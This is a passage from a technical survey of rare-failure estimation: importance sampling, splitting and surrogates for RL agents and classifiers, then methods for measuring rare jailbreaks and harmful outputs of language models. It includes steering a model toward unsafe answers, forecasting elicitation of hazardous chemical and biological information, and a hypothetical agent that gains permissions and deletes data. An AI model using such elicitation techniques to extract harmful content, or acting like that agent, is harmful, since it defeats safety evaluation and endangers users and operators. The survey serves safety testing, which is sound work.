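where $g$ depends only on the starting condition $x$ and $h$ only on the version $\theta$ of the agent. A version that fails 100 times as often supplies 100 times as many examples from which to learn $g$. The predictor may badly misjudge $h$ for the final version, but this doesn't change which starting conditions it ranks as most dangerous.

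To search for a failure, the tester draws 10,000 random poses (or 1,000 tracks), runs the predictor on all of them and tests the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. If the agent passes, the tester draws a new batch. The table gives the median and range, across five agents, of the expected number of episodes to a first failure.

| Task | With the failure predictor | Random testing |
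|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3 to 11) | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) |
| Humanoid | 33 (19 to 56) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |

For the humanoid, the search took about 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The batch size limits how much even a perfect predictor can help. The chosen case's failure probability cannot exceed the sum of the failure probabilities of all $n$ cases in its batch, which averages $n$ times the overall failure probability. With batches of 10,000 poses and one failure in 110,000 episodes, the search therefore needs at least 11 episodes on average to find a failure. The measured 33 is three times that minimum. With batches of 100,000, the median fell to 11.

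A simpler method is to replay the starting conditions that caused failures during training. On the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, but it found none for one of the five agents. An agent can learn to handle the poses it has failed on and still fail on others.

### Importance sampling

A predictor can also reduce the number of tests needed to estimate the failure probability. Testing mostly dangerous cases would exaggerate the failure rate, so importance sampling is used to calculate how much less each failure should count.

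Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of starting condition $x$ in normal use, $f(x)$ the agent's true chance of failing from it, and $q(x)$ the density from which the tester chooses to sample, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

$$P_F = \int f(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx.$$

The tester can therefore sample from $q$ and average the weighted outcomes:

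$$\hat P_F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w(x_t)\,c_t, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $c_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If the proposal picks a case four times as often as normal use would, a failure there counts as a quarter. The estimate is unbiased as long as $q$ is above zero wherever a failure can happen.

The choice of $q$ affects the variance, through the average of $w^2 c$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the smallest possible value:

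$$\int \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}\,dx \;\ge\; \left(\int p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}\,dx\right)^2,$$

with equality when $q$ is proportional to $p\sqrt f$. If the starting condition fully determines the outcome, $f$ is always 0 or 1 and equals its own square root. The best proposal then samples nothing but failures, each with weight $P_F$, and a single sample gives the exact answer. As with the ideal signal $v$, the tester would already have to know $P_F$ to build it.

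The square root matters when chance also affects the run after it starts. Suppose 1% of starting conditions are hard, with a 10% chance of failure, and the rest are easy, with a one in 100,000 chance. The overall failure probability is about 0.1%.

| Proposal | Share of tests on hard conditions | Tests needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 1% | 99,000 |
| Proportional to $p f$ | 99% | 99,000 |
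| Proportional to $p\sqrt f$ | 50% | 3,800 |

Sampling in proportion to the risk itself gives an estimate as noisy here as random sampling does. It tests easy conditions so rarely that a failure on one has a weight of 101, compared with 0.01 for a failure on a hard one, and these occasional large weights add noise to the estimate.

Uesato and colleagues use their predictor $\hat f$ in place of the unknown $f$. They draw a starting condition from normal use and run the agent on it with probability $\sqrt{\hat f}$. Otherwise they discard it, which takes almost no compute. For driving, this method needed 750 episodes to estimate the failure probability within a factor of three in 95% of tests, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000.

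These savings, 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than the savings in finding a first failure, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure. They were still large enough to help choose among the 50 saved versions of the humanoid's controller. The version chosen this way was over three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The last version would have been a poor choice, because reliability rose and fell during training.

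### When the weaker system fails differently

The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. If the final agent has a weakness that no earlier version shared, the predictor may rate the cases that trigger it as safe. The search will then rarely test those cases, and a risk estimate from a limited number of runs will usually be too low.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this danger but give two reasons why it may be smaller in their experiments. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer error. Their humanoid predictor also compares each pose with the most similar ones in its training data and raises its estimate if none is close.

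The same difficulty arises when the substitute is a simulator or another robot. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use a few runs of the real target to correct the substitute's results. Within a group of similar scenarios, they estimate the target's risk as

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i - \beta s_i) + \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_j.$$

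Here $\hat y_i$ is the risk predicted by a model fitted to the target runs, $s$ is the risk measured on the substitute, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly the two are correlated. Suppose the predictions for ten scenarios average 0.30, while the substitute averages 0.50 on the same ten and 0.40 on many others. The ten were evidently harder than usual, so with $\beta = 0.8$ the estimate drops to $0.30 - 0.40 + 0.32 = 0.22$. If the substitute's results are unrelated to the target's, $\beta$ is near zero and they have almost no effect on the estimate.

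In tests on driving, robot arms and a four-legged robot, this method found up to twice as many failures as the strongest alternative with the same number of runs of the target system. However, it uses graded measures of safety, such as the time left before a collision, which makes the search easier than one with only pass or fail results.

### Fitting a model during the test

A tester without a weaker version of the system can build the predictor from the test's own results. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome at an untested point from nearby results and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The model predicts the probability of failure at each input and serves as a surrogate, or stand-in, for the tested system.

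Each round adds three queries and then refits the surrogate. One query goes where the prediction is most uncertain, to look for new failure regions. Another goes near the predicted boundary, where the failure probability $\hat f$ is close to 0.5 and $\hat f(1-\hat f)$ is largest. The last is a random draw from the predicted failure region, weighted by how common each input is in normal use.

They compared these rules on a problem with two separate square failure regions, using 90 queries in total.

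| Rule for choosing queries | Queries that failed | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain prediction | 4% | 4% |
| Predicted boundary | 41% | 94% |
| Predicted failure region | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

The rule that found the most failures gave a poor estimate of their probability. The boundary rule did worst, probably because it used its queries to trace one square and never found the other.

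The main application was a neural network that detects runways for a landing aircraft, with the approach angle and the distance to the runway as inputs. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated approaches, whereas random sampling would be expected to find about six misses. The tester then evaluated the surrogate on a grid of 250,000 points, weighted each point by how common it is, and added up the predicted failures without running the detector again. This gave a failure probability of 0.0058, and the estimate had settled after just over 400 queries.

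Random sampling would need about 17,000 approaches to measure that probability with a 10% error. The error of the surrogate's estimate is unknown because the true value is unknown. On three artificial problems with known answers, its errors were all below 1% after 999 queries. The same type of surrogate, fitted to points chosen without regard to earlier results, had errors of 17% to 58% on two of the problems and 0.3% to 10% on the third.

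This method can start without any known failures because it searches the whole range of inputs instead of sampling them in proportion to how often they occur. In one of the artificial problems, about a third of the input range fails, but those inputs are so rare in normal use that 252,500 random samples produced no estimate. The method has no such advantage with uniform noise around a photograph, because failures fill only a tiny share of the neighbourhood being searched.

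The number of inputs is another obstacle. Moss and colleagues use a grid with 500 points per input, which is manageable for two inputs but requires $3\times10^{13}$ points for five. Other ways of sampling the surrogate avoid the grid, but the surrogate still has to model the shape of the failure region in more dimensions. Fitting time also grows with the cube of the number of queries.

A surrogate has more to learn from when the system returns a graded value rather than only pass or fail. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses graded values in a similar loop of fitting, querying and refitting.

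### Steering a run one step at a time

Systems that act over time have too many inputs for this kind of surrogate. In one simulation by Delecki and colleagues, an F-16 fighter recovers from a dive while its sensors give six slightly wrong readings at each of 200 steps, so a proposal for the whole run would have to cover 1,200 numbers.

They instead learn a proposal $q(x \mid s)$ for a single step, which depends on the current state $s$. The same small neural network then chooses the disturbance $x$ at every step. If $d(x \mid s)$ is the natural probability density of a disturbance, the weight of a run is

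$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{d(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The weights can become extreme because small differences multiply. If the proposal makes each disturbance in a 20-step run twice as likely as normal, the run's weight is about one in a million.

Learning such a proposal also requires failures, which Delecki and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem. They avoid it by replacing the pass-or-fail outcome with a smooth curve, so that a run that nearly fails counts for more than one that stays far from failure. This requires a graded measure of how close each run came to failing. With only pass-or-fail results, their method would have nothing to learn from until it found a failure by chance.

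The table gives the average size of the error over ten trials of 50,000 runs. The cross-entropy method, a common alternative, repeatedly refits its proposal to the most promising runs. In this comparison, its proposal did not depend on the current state.

| System | Failure probability | Random sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | $2.0\times10^{-5}$ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
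| Car at a crosswalk | $5.9\times10^{-5}$ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | $2.2\times10^{-5}$ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 | $6.6\times10^{-5}$ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The reference values come from ten million random runs. That leaves an error of about 7% in the pendulum's reference value, so the test could not show closer agreement than the 6% difference.

The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. The cross-entropy proposal learned to push it in only one direction, so it found only the falls on that side and underestimated the failure probability by 54% on average. The state-dependent proposal pushes the pendulum whichever way it is already leaning, so it finds falls on both sides.

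### Distance to known failures

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses known failures to build a score for subset simulation. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns each input into a list of numbers so that failures and normal cases form separate clusters. The score measures how close a new case lies to the failures.

One of their scores measures how far a case has moved along the line from the average normal case to the average failure. Suppose those averages are $(0,0)$ and $(3,4)$, which are 5 apart. The unit vector from the first to the second is $(0.6, 0.8)$, so a case at $(1,2)$ scores $0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$, while the average failure scores 5. Subset simulation can raise its threshold on this score just as it does on $J$.

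The method was tested on misclassified MNIST digits, where the failure probability averaged 0.4% over 100 images. The five best scores had mean absolute errors between 0.000011 and 0.000015. Subset simulation with SAFARI's tuned settings had an error of 0.0057, roughly 400 to 500 times as large.

This comparison overstates the benefit of the learned scores because the baseline's average estimate was more than twice the true value, an error that Wang and colleagues attribute to a badly set threshold. Failures were also common enough to estimate by random sampling. With the 447,160 queries per image that the baseline used, random sampling would have had an average error below 0.0001, at least 60 times smaller than the baseline's. The learned scores used more queries than the baseline, between 660,000 and 715,000.

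Random sampling also supplied the data and the reference values, using a million altered copies of each image. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method works when random sampling finds no failures to learn from.

Their other test concerned jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its safety rules. The encoder used the hidden activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier that labels the chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe. The tester needs access to the classifier's internals, but the chatbot can remain a black box.

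The score did not match the classifier's verdict exactly, so they corrected for the difference. If $A$ is the event that the score passes its threshold and $T$ is a real jailbreak, then

$$P(T) = P(A)\,\frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(A \mid T)}.$$

Suppose one case in 10,000 passes the threshold, 90% of the cases that pass are jailbreaks, and 75% of all jailbreaks pass. The jailbreak probability is then $0.0001 \times 0.9/0.75 = 0.00012$. Both percentages come from labelled examples, so this step also requires known failures.

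The best score had a mean error of 2.6%, but the reference probabilities were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be much larger. If the same labelled records supplied both the correction and the reference, the formula would also make the two agree almost automatically. The jailbreaks were rare only because Wang and colleagues multiplied the attacks' success rate, 5% to 25%, by the share of users they assumed to be attackers, for example one in 1,000.

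The error depended heavily on the choice of score. A distance measure that was among the best five on MNIST had an error of 57% here, and a classifier trained to separate jailbreaks from other answers had an error of 115%. With one attacker per 1,000 users, even if an attack is 1,000 times as likely as a harmless query to pass the threshold, the estimate is twice the true value, because the two groups contribute equally to the count.

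The same score still worked on a different style of attack, but only after the correction was measured again on the new attacks. The error was 2.9% with the new correction and about 42% with the old one.

### Missed failure regions

A proposal that almost never samples some of the failures can produce an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a system with one disturbance $X$, which follows a standard normal distribution. The system fails if $X$ is above a high threshold or below a low one, but the tester knows only about the high threshold and centres the proposal there.

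Suppose the thresholds are 4 and −3. The true failure probability is 0.00138, nearly all of it from values below −3. A sample from a normal distribution centred on 4 falls below −3 about once in $10^{12}$ draws, so a test with 10,000 samples will almost certainly miss those failures. The estimate will then be about 0.000032, which is 44 times too low, with an apparent error of only 2%.

The estimate is right on average only because of rare, enormous overestimates, as it is when subset simulation loses a region. A single sample below −3 among the 10,000 would have a weight of nearly 500 million or more, which would push the estimated probability to at least 48,000.

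Yang and colleagues, who build proposals for text generation, call this problem under-coverage. Helal and Elvira found that two other adaptive methods gave biased estimates, and that the bias tended to grow as failures became rarer or the number of samples fell.

Uesato and colleagues argue that their proposal distribution covers the failures well, because the variance would become very large if it badly undersampled them. In Arief and colleagues' example, though, the observed variance becomes large only once a sample lands in the missed region. The humanoid estimates' agreement with 20 million random episodes is better evidence, but most testers have no such reference.

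One safeguard is to draw some of the samples from normal use. If these make up 10% of the total, no weight can exceed 10. In the example above, 10,000 samples would then include an average of 1.35 from the missed side, with a 26% chance of including none. A run of 100,000 samples would almost certainly include several. But this protects only against failures that random sampling could find with a tenth as many samples.

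*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines this kind of exploration with several proposals that repel one another, so they spread over different failure regions. The paper reports accurate estimates on problems with several failure regions. The method needs no failures to start with, but it learns from a graded value rather than a pass-or-fail outcome.

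Another approach is to guarantee a limit on the error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives such a limit for a finite number of samples, using concentration inequalities such as Hoeffding's. In their standard form, these inequalities require a known limit on the weights, and the proposal centred on 4 does not provide one.

Arief and colleagues aim for an upper limit on the failure probability instead. They assume that making a failing disturbance more extreme never makes it safe. If a test with disturbances $(2,3)$ passes, $(1,2)$ must be safe too, because both numbers are smaller. Their method treats every case that no passing test has ruled out as a possible failure. It then finds the most likely cases in each part of the region formed by these possible failures, centres part of the proposal on each, and estimates the region's total probability.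 The region contains all the real failures, so its probability is at least the true failure probability, although sampling error can make the estimate too low.

The assumption is reasonable for some physical disturbances, such as how hard the car in front brakes. It is much less reasonable for images, where a larger change to a pixel can undo a misclassification. The limit can also be very loose when there are many inputs. With 20 independent inputs, the chance that one random case is smaller than another in every input is about one in a million, so 1,000 randomly chosen passing tests would rule out at most about 0.1% of cases. Passing tests close to the failure region rule out more, but the tester has to know roughly where that region is to choose them.

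## How are rare failures of language models found and measured?

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and draws the next one at random. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

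An image can be changed slightly by brightening a pixel, but changing a prompt means swapping whole tokens, so the small random moves of subset simulation have no direct counterpart in text. The number of possible texts is also enormous. The 50,257-token vocabulary of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of just ten tokens.

The same prompt can also produce different responses, so even a fixed input has a failure probability between 0 and 1. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer, first when the model always picks its most likely token and then across 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request.

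| Model | Most likely tokens | 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes matter more as the number of answers grows. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would report at least one harmful answer for 63% of requests, even if the tested model never gave any. The figures in the last column may therefore be too high.

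Across all users, the failure probability is an average over prompts:

$$P_F=\sum_x p(x)\,P(\text{failure}\mid x).$$

A failure rate of $10^{-6}$ could mean that one prompt in a million always fails, or that every prompt fails once in a million responses. Some methods look for rare prompts and others for rare responses to one prompt. The methods also differ in the access to the model they need.

| Method | What is rare | Access needed |
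|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | either | text only |
| Splitting on activations | prompts | white-box: activations and output layer |
| Forecasting from the riskiest prompts | prompts | token probabilities, or many responses per prompt |
| Sampling from a steered model | responses | white-box: activations, which the tester also alters |
| Iterative proposals | responses | white-box: weights and gradients |
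| Path sampling | responses | text, and a way to continue a partial response |
| Weighted ensemble, guided by a score | responses | text, and a way to continue a partial response |
| Weighted ensemble, guided by hidden states | responses | white-box: activations |

SCARCE falls in between, with white-box access to a safety classifier but not to the chatbot.

### Random prompts and one target token

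Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a very simple version of the rare-prompt problem. The prompt is a string of tokens drawn independently at random, the model always outputs its highest-scoring next token, and a failure occurs when that token is a chosen target. The failure probabilities of interest lie between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses the same setting, with eight prompt distributions and three small networks of one, two and four layers. The reference values come from about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution. A target with a probability of $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in that many prompts, so its reference value has an error of 48%.

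Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling. They search for prompts that make the target likely and reweight the results, but for the rarest targets they often find no such prompt and return an estimate of zero.

Their other method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works on the activations just before the output layer, which are 512 numbers per prompt in these networks. It splits each recorded activation into a part that favours the target and a remainder, then pairs every part with every remainder. Pairing them across 65,536 prompts gives 4.3 billion artificial activations without running the network again. This assumes that the two parts are independent, which may not be true. In these tests, QLD usually overestimated the probability, most of all for the rarest targets.

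The newer method applies splitting to the same activations. Its score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the highest logit when the score reaches zero, just as a misclassification occurs when $J$ reaches zero. At each level, the method keeps the top 40% of 2,000 activations, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy 900 times. Estimating a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 levels, or about 41 million evaluations of the output layer.

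Accepting or rejecting a move depends on how common each activation is. No formula gives this, so the method fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the recorded activations. The moves follow the gradient of this distribution, which keeps the copies among plausible activations, while the rising threshold pushes them towards the target.

The accuracy of the estimate then depends on the fit. On the hardest prompt distribution, a fit with Gaussian tails gave estimates at least a thousand times too low for 92% of the 12 targets tested. With the heavier tails used in the main experiments, this happened for 8%.

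The next table gives the average loss for each network under a measure that treats overestimates and underestimates alike. On this scale, a tenfold error scores about 3, a hundredfold error 16 and a thousandfold error 59.

| Layers | Better of the two prompt searches | QLD | Splitting on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 380 | 47 | 28 |

Splitting does best on one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as QLD on two-layer models. Its advantage is less consistent, especially on two-layer models, without the targets that have the least reliable reference values. QLD does best at all three sizes under a loss that penalizes underestimates more heavily.

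Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD. Neither method necessarily gives the developer a failing prompt to study, because an artificial activation may not correspond to any text. All three networks are tiny by current standards, and strings of independent tokens don't resemble real requests, so it is unclear how well the results would apply to a deployed chatbot.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

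A developer may have 1,000 test prompts but expect millions of real ones, a few of which will probably be riskier than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how risky those prompts will be. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability (the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour) and extrapolate from the ten highest values.

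Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest values follow

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}.$$

The constants $C$ and $k$ come from a straight line fitted to the ten highest values, after taking logarithms of both sides.

Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-6}$. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If each further tenfold increase also shrinks it by a quarter, it will be 4.5 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then produce a failure about once in 2,400 responses, although random testing with one response to each of the original 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find no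 failures.

The forecast is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test set. If the highest value had been $10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-6}$, a line through the same two points would put the risk for one prompt in 100,000 at about 1%, 26 times the original forecast.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for hazardous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and the base models from which Anthropic trained them. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

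| | Extreme-value forecast | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, so the method is often useful but occasionally fails badly. It did better with larger test sets, and 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

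Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it. A tester can compute that probability from a single run of the model if the interface returns token probabilities, but it misses the many other ways a model can word a harmful answer. Estimating the chance of any harmful answer from text alone requires sampling many responses to each prompt.

The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. If so, the forecast can be turned into the chance of at least one failure among $n$ responses:

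$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

For 10,000 prompts with elicitation probabilities of $10^{-5}$ each, this is 9.5%, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

### Sampling from an altered model

Forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, but small probabilities take many samples to measure. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling. They make a version of the model that misbehaves more often, sample from it, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model relative to the modified one.

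To make the altered version, they record hidden activations on safe and unsafe examples and subtract one average from the other. They then add the resulting vector to the activations while the model writes, which steers it towards unsafe responses. This method requires white-box access and examples of the unwanted behaviour.

The weight is a product of ratios, as it is for the step-by-step disturbances in a simulation. Each token contributes one ratio, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. If steering makes each token of a 100-token response just 5% more likely, the weight is 0.0076. Angell and colleagues can switch back to the original model partway through the response, after which every ratio is 1. Switching after ten tokens raises the weight in this example to 0.61. Steering only the opening often works because the opening words can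 determine whether a model refuses.

They can also mix some of the original model's probabilities into each step. If a tenth of every token's probability comes from the original model, no token's ratio can exceed 10, but the ratios for ten steered tokens could still multiply to a weight of $10^{10}$. Mixing whole responses in the same proportion, as in the earlier safeguard for importance sampling, would cap the total weight at 10.

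With 1,000 steered responses per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues say that steering reduces the number of responses needed by a factor of 10 to 20 overall, and that 500 steered responses can be enough for probabilities near $10^{-4}$. The evidence for probabilities this low is weak, because 10,000 ordinary responses would contain only one failure on average, which gives the reference estimate an error of about 100%. The comparison also excluded requests whose ordinary responses contained no failures.

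The method also showed how much a request's wording matters. For one harmful request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was $5\times10^{-12}$, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings had a probability of 0.0015. The second figure is large enough to check by random sampling, but the first is not.

Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. Because they split the rewordings at random, nearly every request had versions in both groups, so the test does not show how well the predictions work for new topics.

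### Proposals that improve step by step

Yang and colleagues alter the model's weights, which gives them more freedom than steering along one direction. They need no examples of the failure. At each step of their method, Iterative Unalignment, the altered model writes a batch of responses, and an optimiser changes its weights to increase the average of

$$S(y)-\lambda R(y).$$

$S$ is an auxiliary signal that rises as the failure becomes more likely, and $R$ measures how far the altered model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. If the importance weights become too uneven, the method raises $\lambda$ to keep the altered model closer to the original. After training, the method draws new responses from the altered model and reweights them.

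The formula for the error shows why both terms matter. If a share $r$ of the altered model's responses fail, the squared relative error with $N$ responses is

$$\varepsilon^2=\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the alteration has raised the probabilities of the different ways of failing. It is zero if all of them have become more likely by the same factor. With $r=0.2$ and 128 responses, the error is 18% when $\chi^2=0$ and 65% when $\chi^2=10$, although the altered model fails equally often in both cases.

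A useful signal must therefore favour every important way of failing, but it can also favour some harmless responses. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains extra permissions and deletes data. A signal based only on the delete command would also favour attempts that are blocked because the agent lacks permission. Those attempts would waste some samples, but a signal that ignored one common way of deleting data could make the estimate far too low.

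To check estimates as small as $10^{-9}$, they chose events whose probability they could measure without waiting for the events to happen. In the main test, the event is that a given token appears somewhere in the response. At every step, the model gives the probability of that token coming next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the sums over ordinary responses, estimates the event's probability. For the rarest events reported, these reference values had errors of around 1%.

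On GPT-2 Small, after training, 128 responses per estimate were enough to keep 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16, on average, for events rarer than $10^{-7}$. The 800-fold saving mentioned earlier includes the compute spent on training. But the signal in this test was the target token's log-probability, which is about as good as a signal can be. To estimate how often an agent deletes a database, a tester would have to design a signal and could not easily check whether it misses some ways of failing.

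### Rewriting the end of a response

Path sampling, which comes from the simulation of molecules, leaves the model unaltered. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start with a complete response, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. They then accept or reject the new version according to its score $\phi$. If all responses have the same length and the cut point is uniformly random, the model's own probabilities cancel, and the chance of acceptance is

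$$A=\min\{1,\;e^{\beta(\phi_{\text{new}}-\phi_{\text{old}})}\},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the search prefers high scores. With $\beta=1$, it accepts a version that scores 2 points lower 13.5% of the time. The tester therefore needs only text, a score and a way to continue a partial response. Dorman and colleagues run the search with several values of $\beta$ and combine the results to recover the original probabilities.

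They tested this on a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories. They scored the stories with a readability index that rises with word and sentence length, so a high score means the story is too hard for children. With about 400 million tokens per method, path sampling measured probabilities several orders of magnitude below the smallest that random sampling could measure.

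Some of the high-scoring stories repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model had given many of them a high probability. A developer could watch for such repetition while the model is writing, whereas the readability index needs complete sentences.

Estimates for the rarest events are less certain. Some changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the number of steps, and random sampling was too sparse to check them. Yang and colleagues also tried path sampling on their events, but found no failures for those rarer than about $10^{-5}$. They attribute this to the method's small changes, which make isolated groups of failing responses hard to reach.

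### Copying and merging partial responses

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the model unaltered but changes which partial responses get continued. Its method, weighted ensemble, was first used in the 1990s to simulate proteins. It is related to splitting, but it keeps some low-scoring cases at every stage instead of discarding them all.

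The method starts $N$ responses, each with weight $1/N$, and pauses them at fixed checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it sorts the responses into bins by some signal of how likely they are to fail. It then merges responses in crowded bins and copies responses in sparse ones, so that each occupied bin has about the same number. The total weight in each bin stays the same, and the model continues every response with its usual probabilities.

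The table follows eight responses through two checkpoints, with invented numbers.

| Stage | Low-risk bin | High-risk bin |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint, before | 6 responses, total weight 0.75 | 2 responses, total weight 0.25 |
| First checkpoint, after | 4 responses of 0.1875 | 4 responses of 0.0625 |
| Second checkpoint, before | 7 responses, total weight 0.9375 | 1 response, total weight 0.0625 |
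| Second checkpoint, after | 4 responses of 0.2344 | 4 copies of 0.0156 |
| End | none fail | 2 fail |

The estimate is the total weight of the failures, $2\times0.0156=0.031$. With eight ordinary responses, the smallest estimate above zero would be 0.125.

To fill the places in a bin, the method draws responses with replacement, in proportion to their weights. If a bin has total weight $W$ and $n$ places, a response of weight $w$ gets $nw/W$ copies on average, and each copy has weight $W/n$. Its expected weight after the draw is

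$$n\times\frac{w}{W}\times\frac{W}{n}=w.$$

Each response's weight stays the same on average, however the bins are chosen. The model also continues each response normally, so the estimate is unbiased with any signal, even a random one.

A poor signal makes individual estimates vary more. Suppose that one of the seven responses in the low-risk bin at the second checkpoint, with weight 0.0625, is almost certain to fail. Each of the four draws picks it with probability $0.0625/0.9375$, or 6.7%, so there is a 76% chance that none of them picks it. If it is picked, each copy has weight 0.2344, nearly four times the original weight. As when subset simulation loses a failure region, the estimates are still right on average across runs, but most runs give too low an estimate.

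For large $N$, each checkpoint adds to the variance, apart from the overall factor of $1/N$,

$$\sum_b\frac{\pi_b^2}{\alpha_b}\,(U_b+V_b).$$

For bin $b$, $\pi_b$ is the probability that an ordinary response would be in the bin at that point, and $\alpha_b$ is the bin's share of the places. $V_b$ is the variance of the true failure probability $v$ among the bin's partial responses, and $U_b$ is the average variance that the next stretch of writing adds. A good signal groups responses with similar values of $v$, which makes $V_b$ small. The signal does not need to give the value of $v$, as with adaptive multilevel splitting.

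Early in a response, there may be nothing bad for the score that defines the failure to detect. Liu and colleagues therefore first group responses with similar hidden states, which can carry information about how the text will continue, and switch to the score at a later checkpoint. This switch adds no bias.

### How much does weighted ensemble save?

Liu and colleagues' main example is a toxic continuation of a children's story, which has a probability of $1.24\times10^{-5}$. Each run used 14,336 responses. The gain is the number of random samples equivalent to one weighted-ensemble sample.

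| Signal | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that estimated zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $2.14\times10^{-5}$ | $7.00\times10^{-5}$ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Score on the partial text | $1.86\times10^{-5}$ | $4.79\times10^{-5}$ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Hidden states early, score later | $1.29\times10^{-5}$ | $2.00\times10^{-5}$ | 2.9% | 2.16 |

Random sampling with the same number of responses would have a standard deviation of $2.94\times10^{-5}$. Dividing the square of this value by the square of each standard deviation in the table reproduces all three gains. A random signal therefore does worse than random sampling, because the copying and merging add noise for no benefit. The score alone also does worse than random sampling.

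Even the best version's estimates have a standard deviation 1.6 times the true probability. Reducing that to 10% of the true probability would take about 3.7 million responses, compared with 8.1 million for random sampling. This version is much better than random sampling at finding at least one failure. Only 2.9% of its runs found none, whereas about 84% of random tests of the same size would find none.

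The gain of 2.16 is uncertain because it comes from about 40 runs with very uneven results. Liu and colleagues also tried several versions with different hidden layers, and one in the same comparison had a gain of 1.01. A tester who picks a layer without trying several might therefore save nothing.

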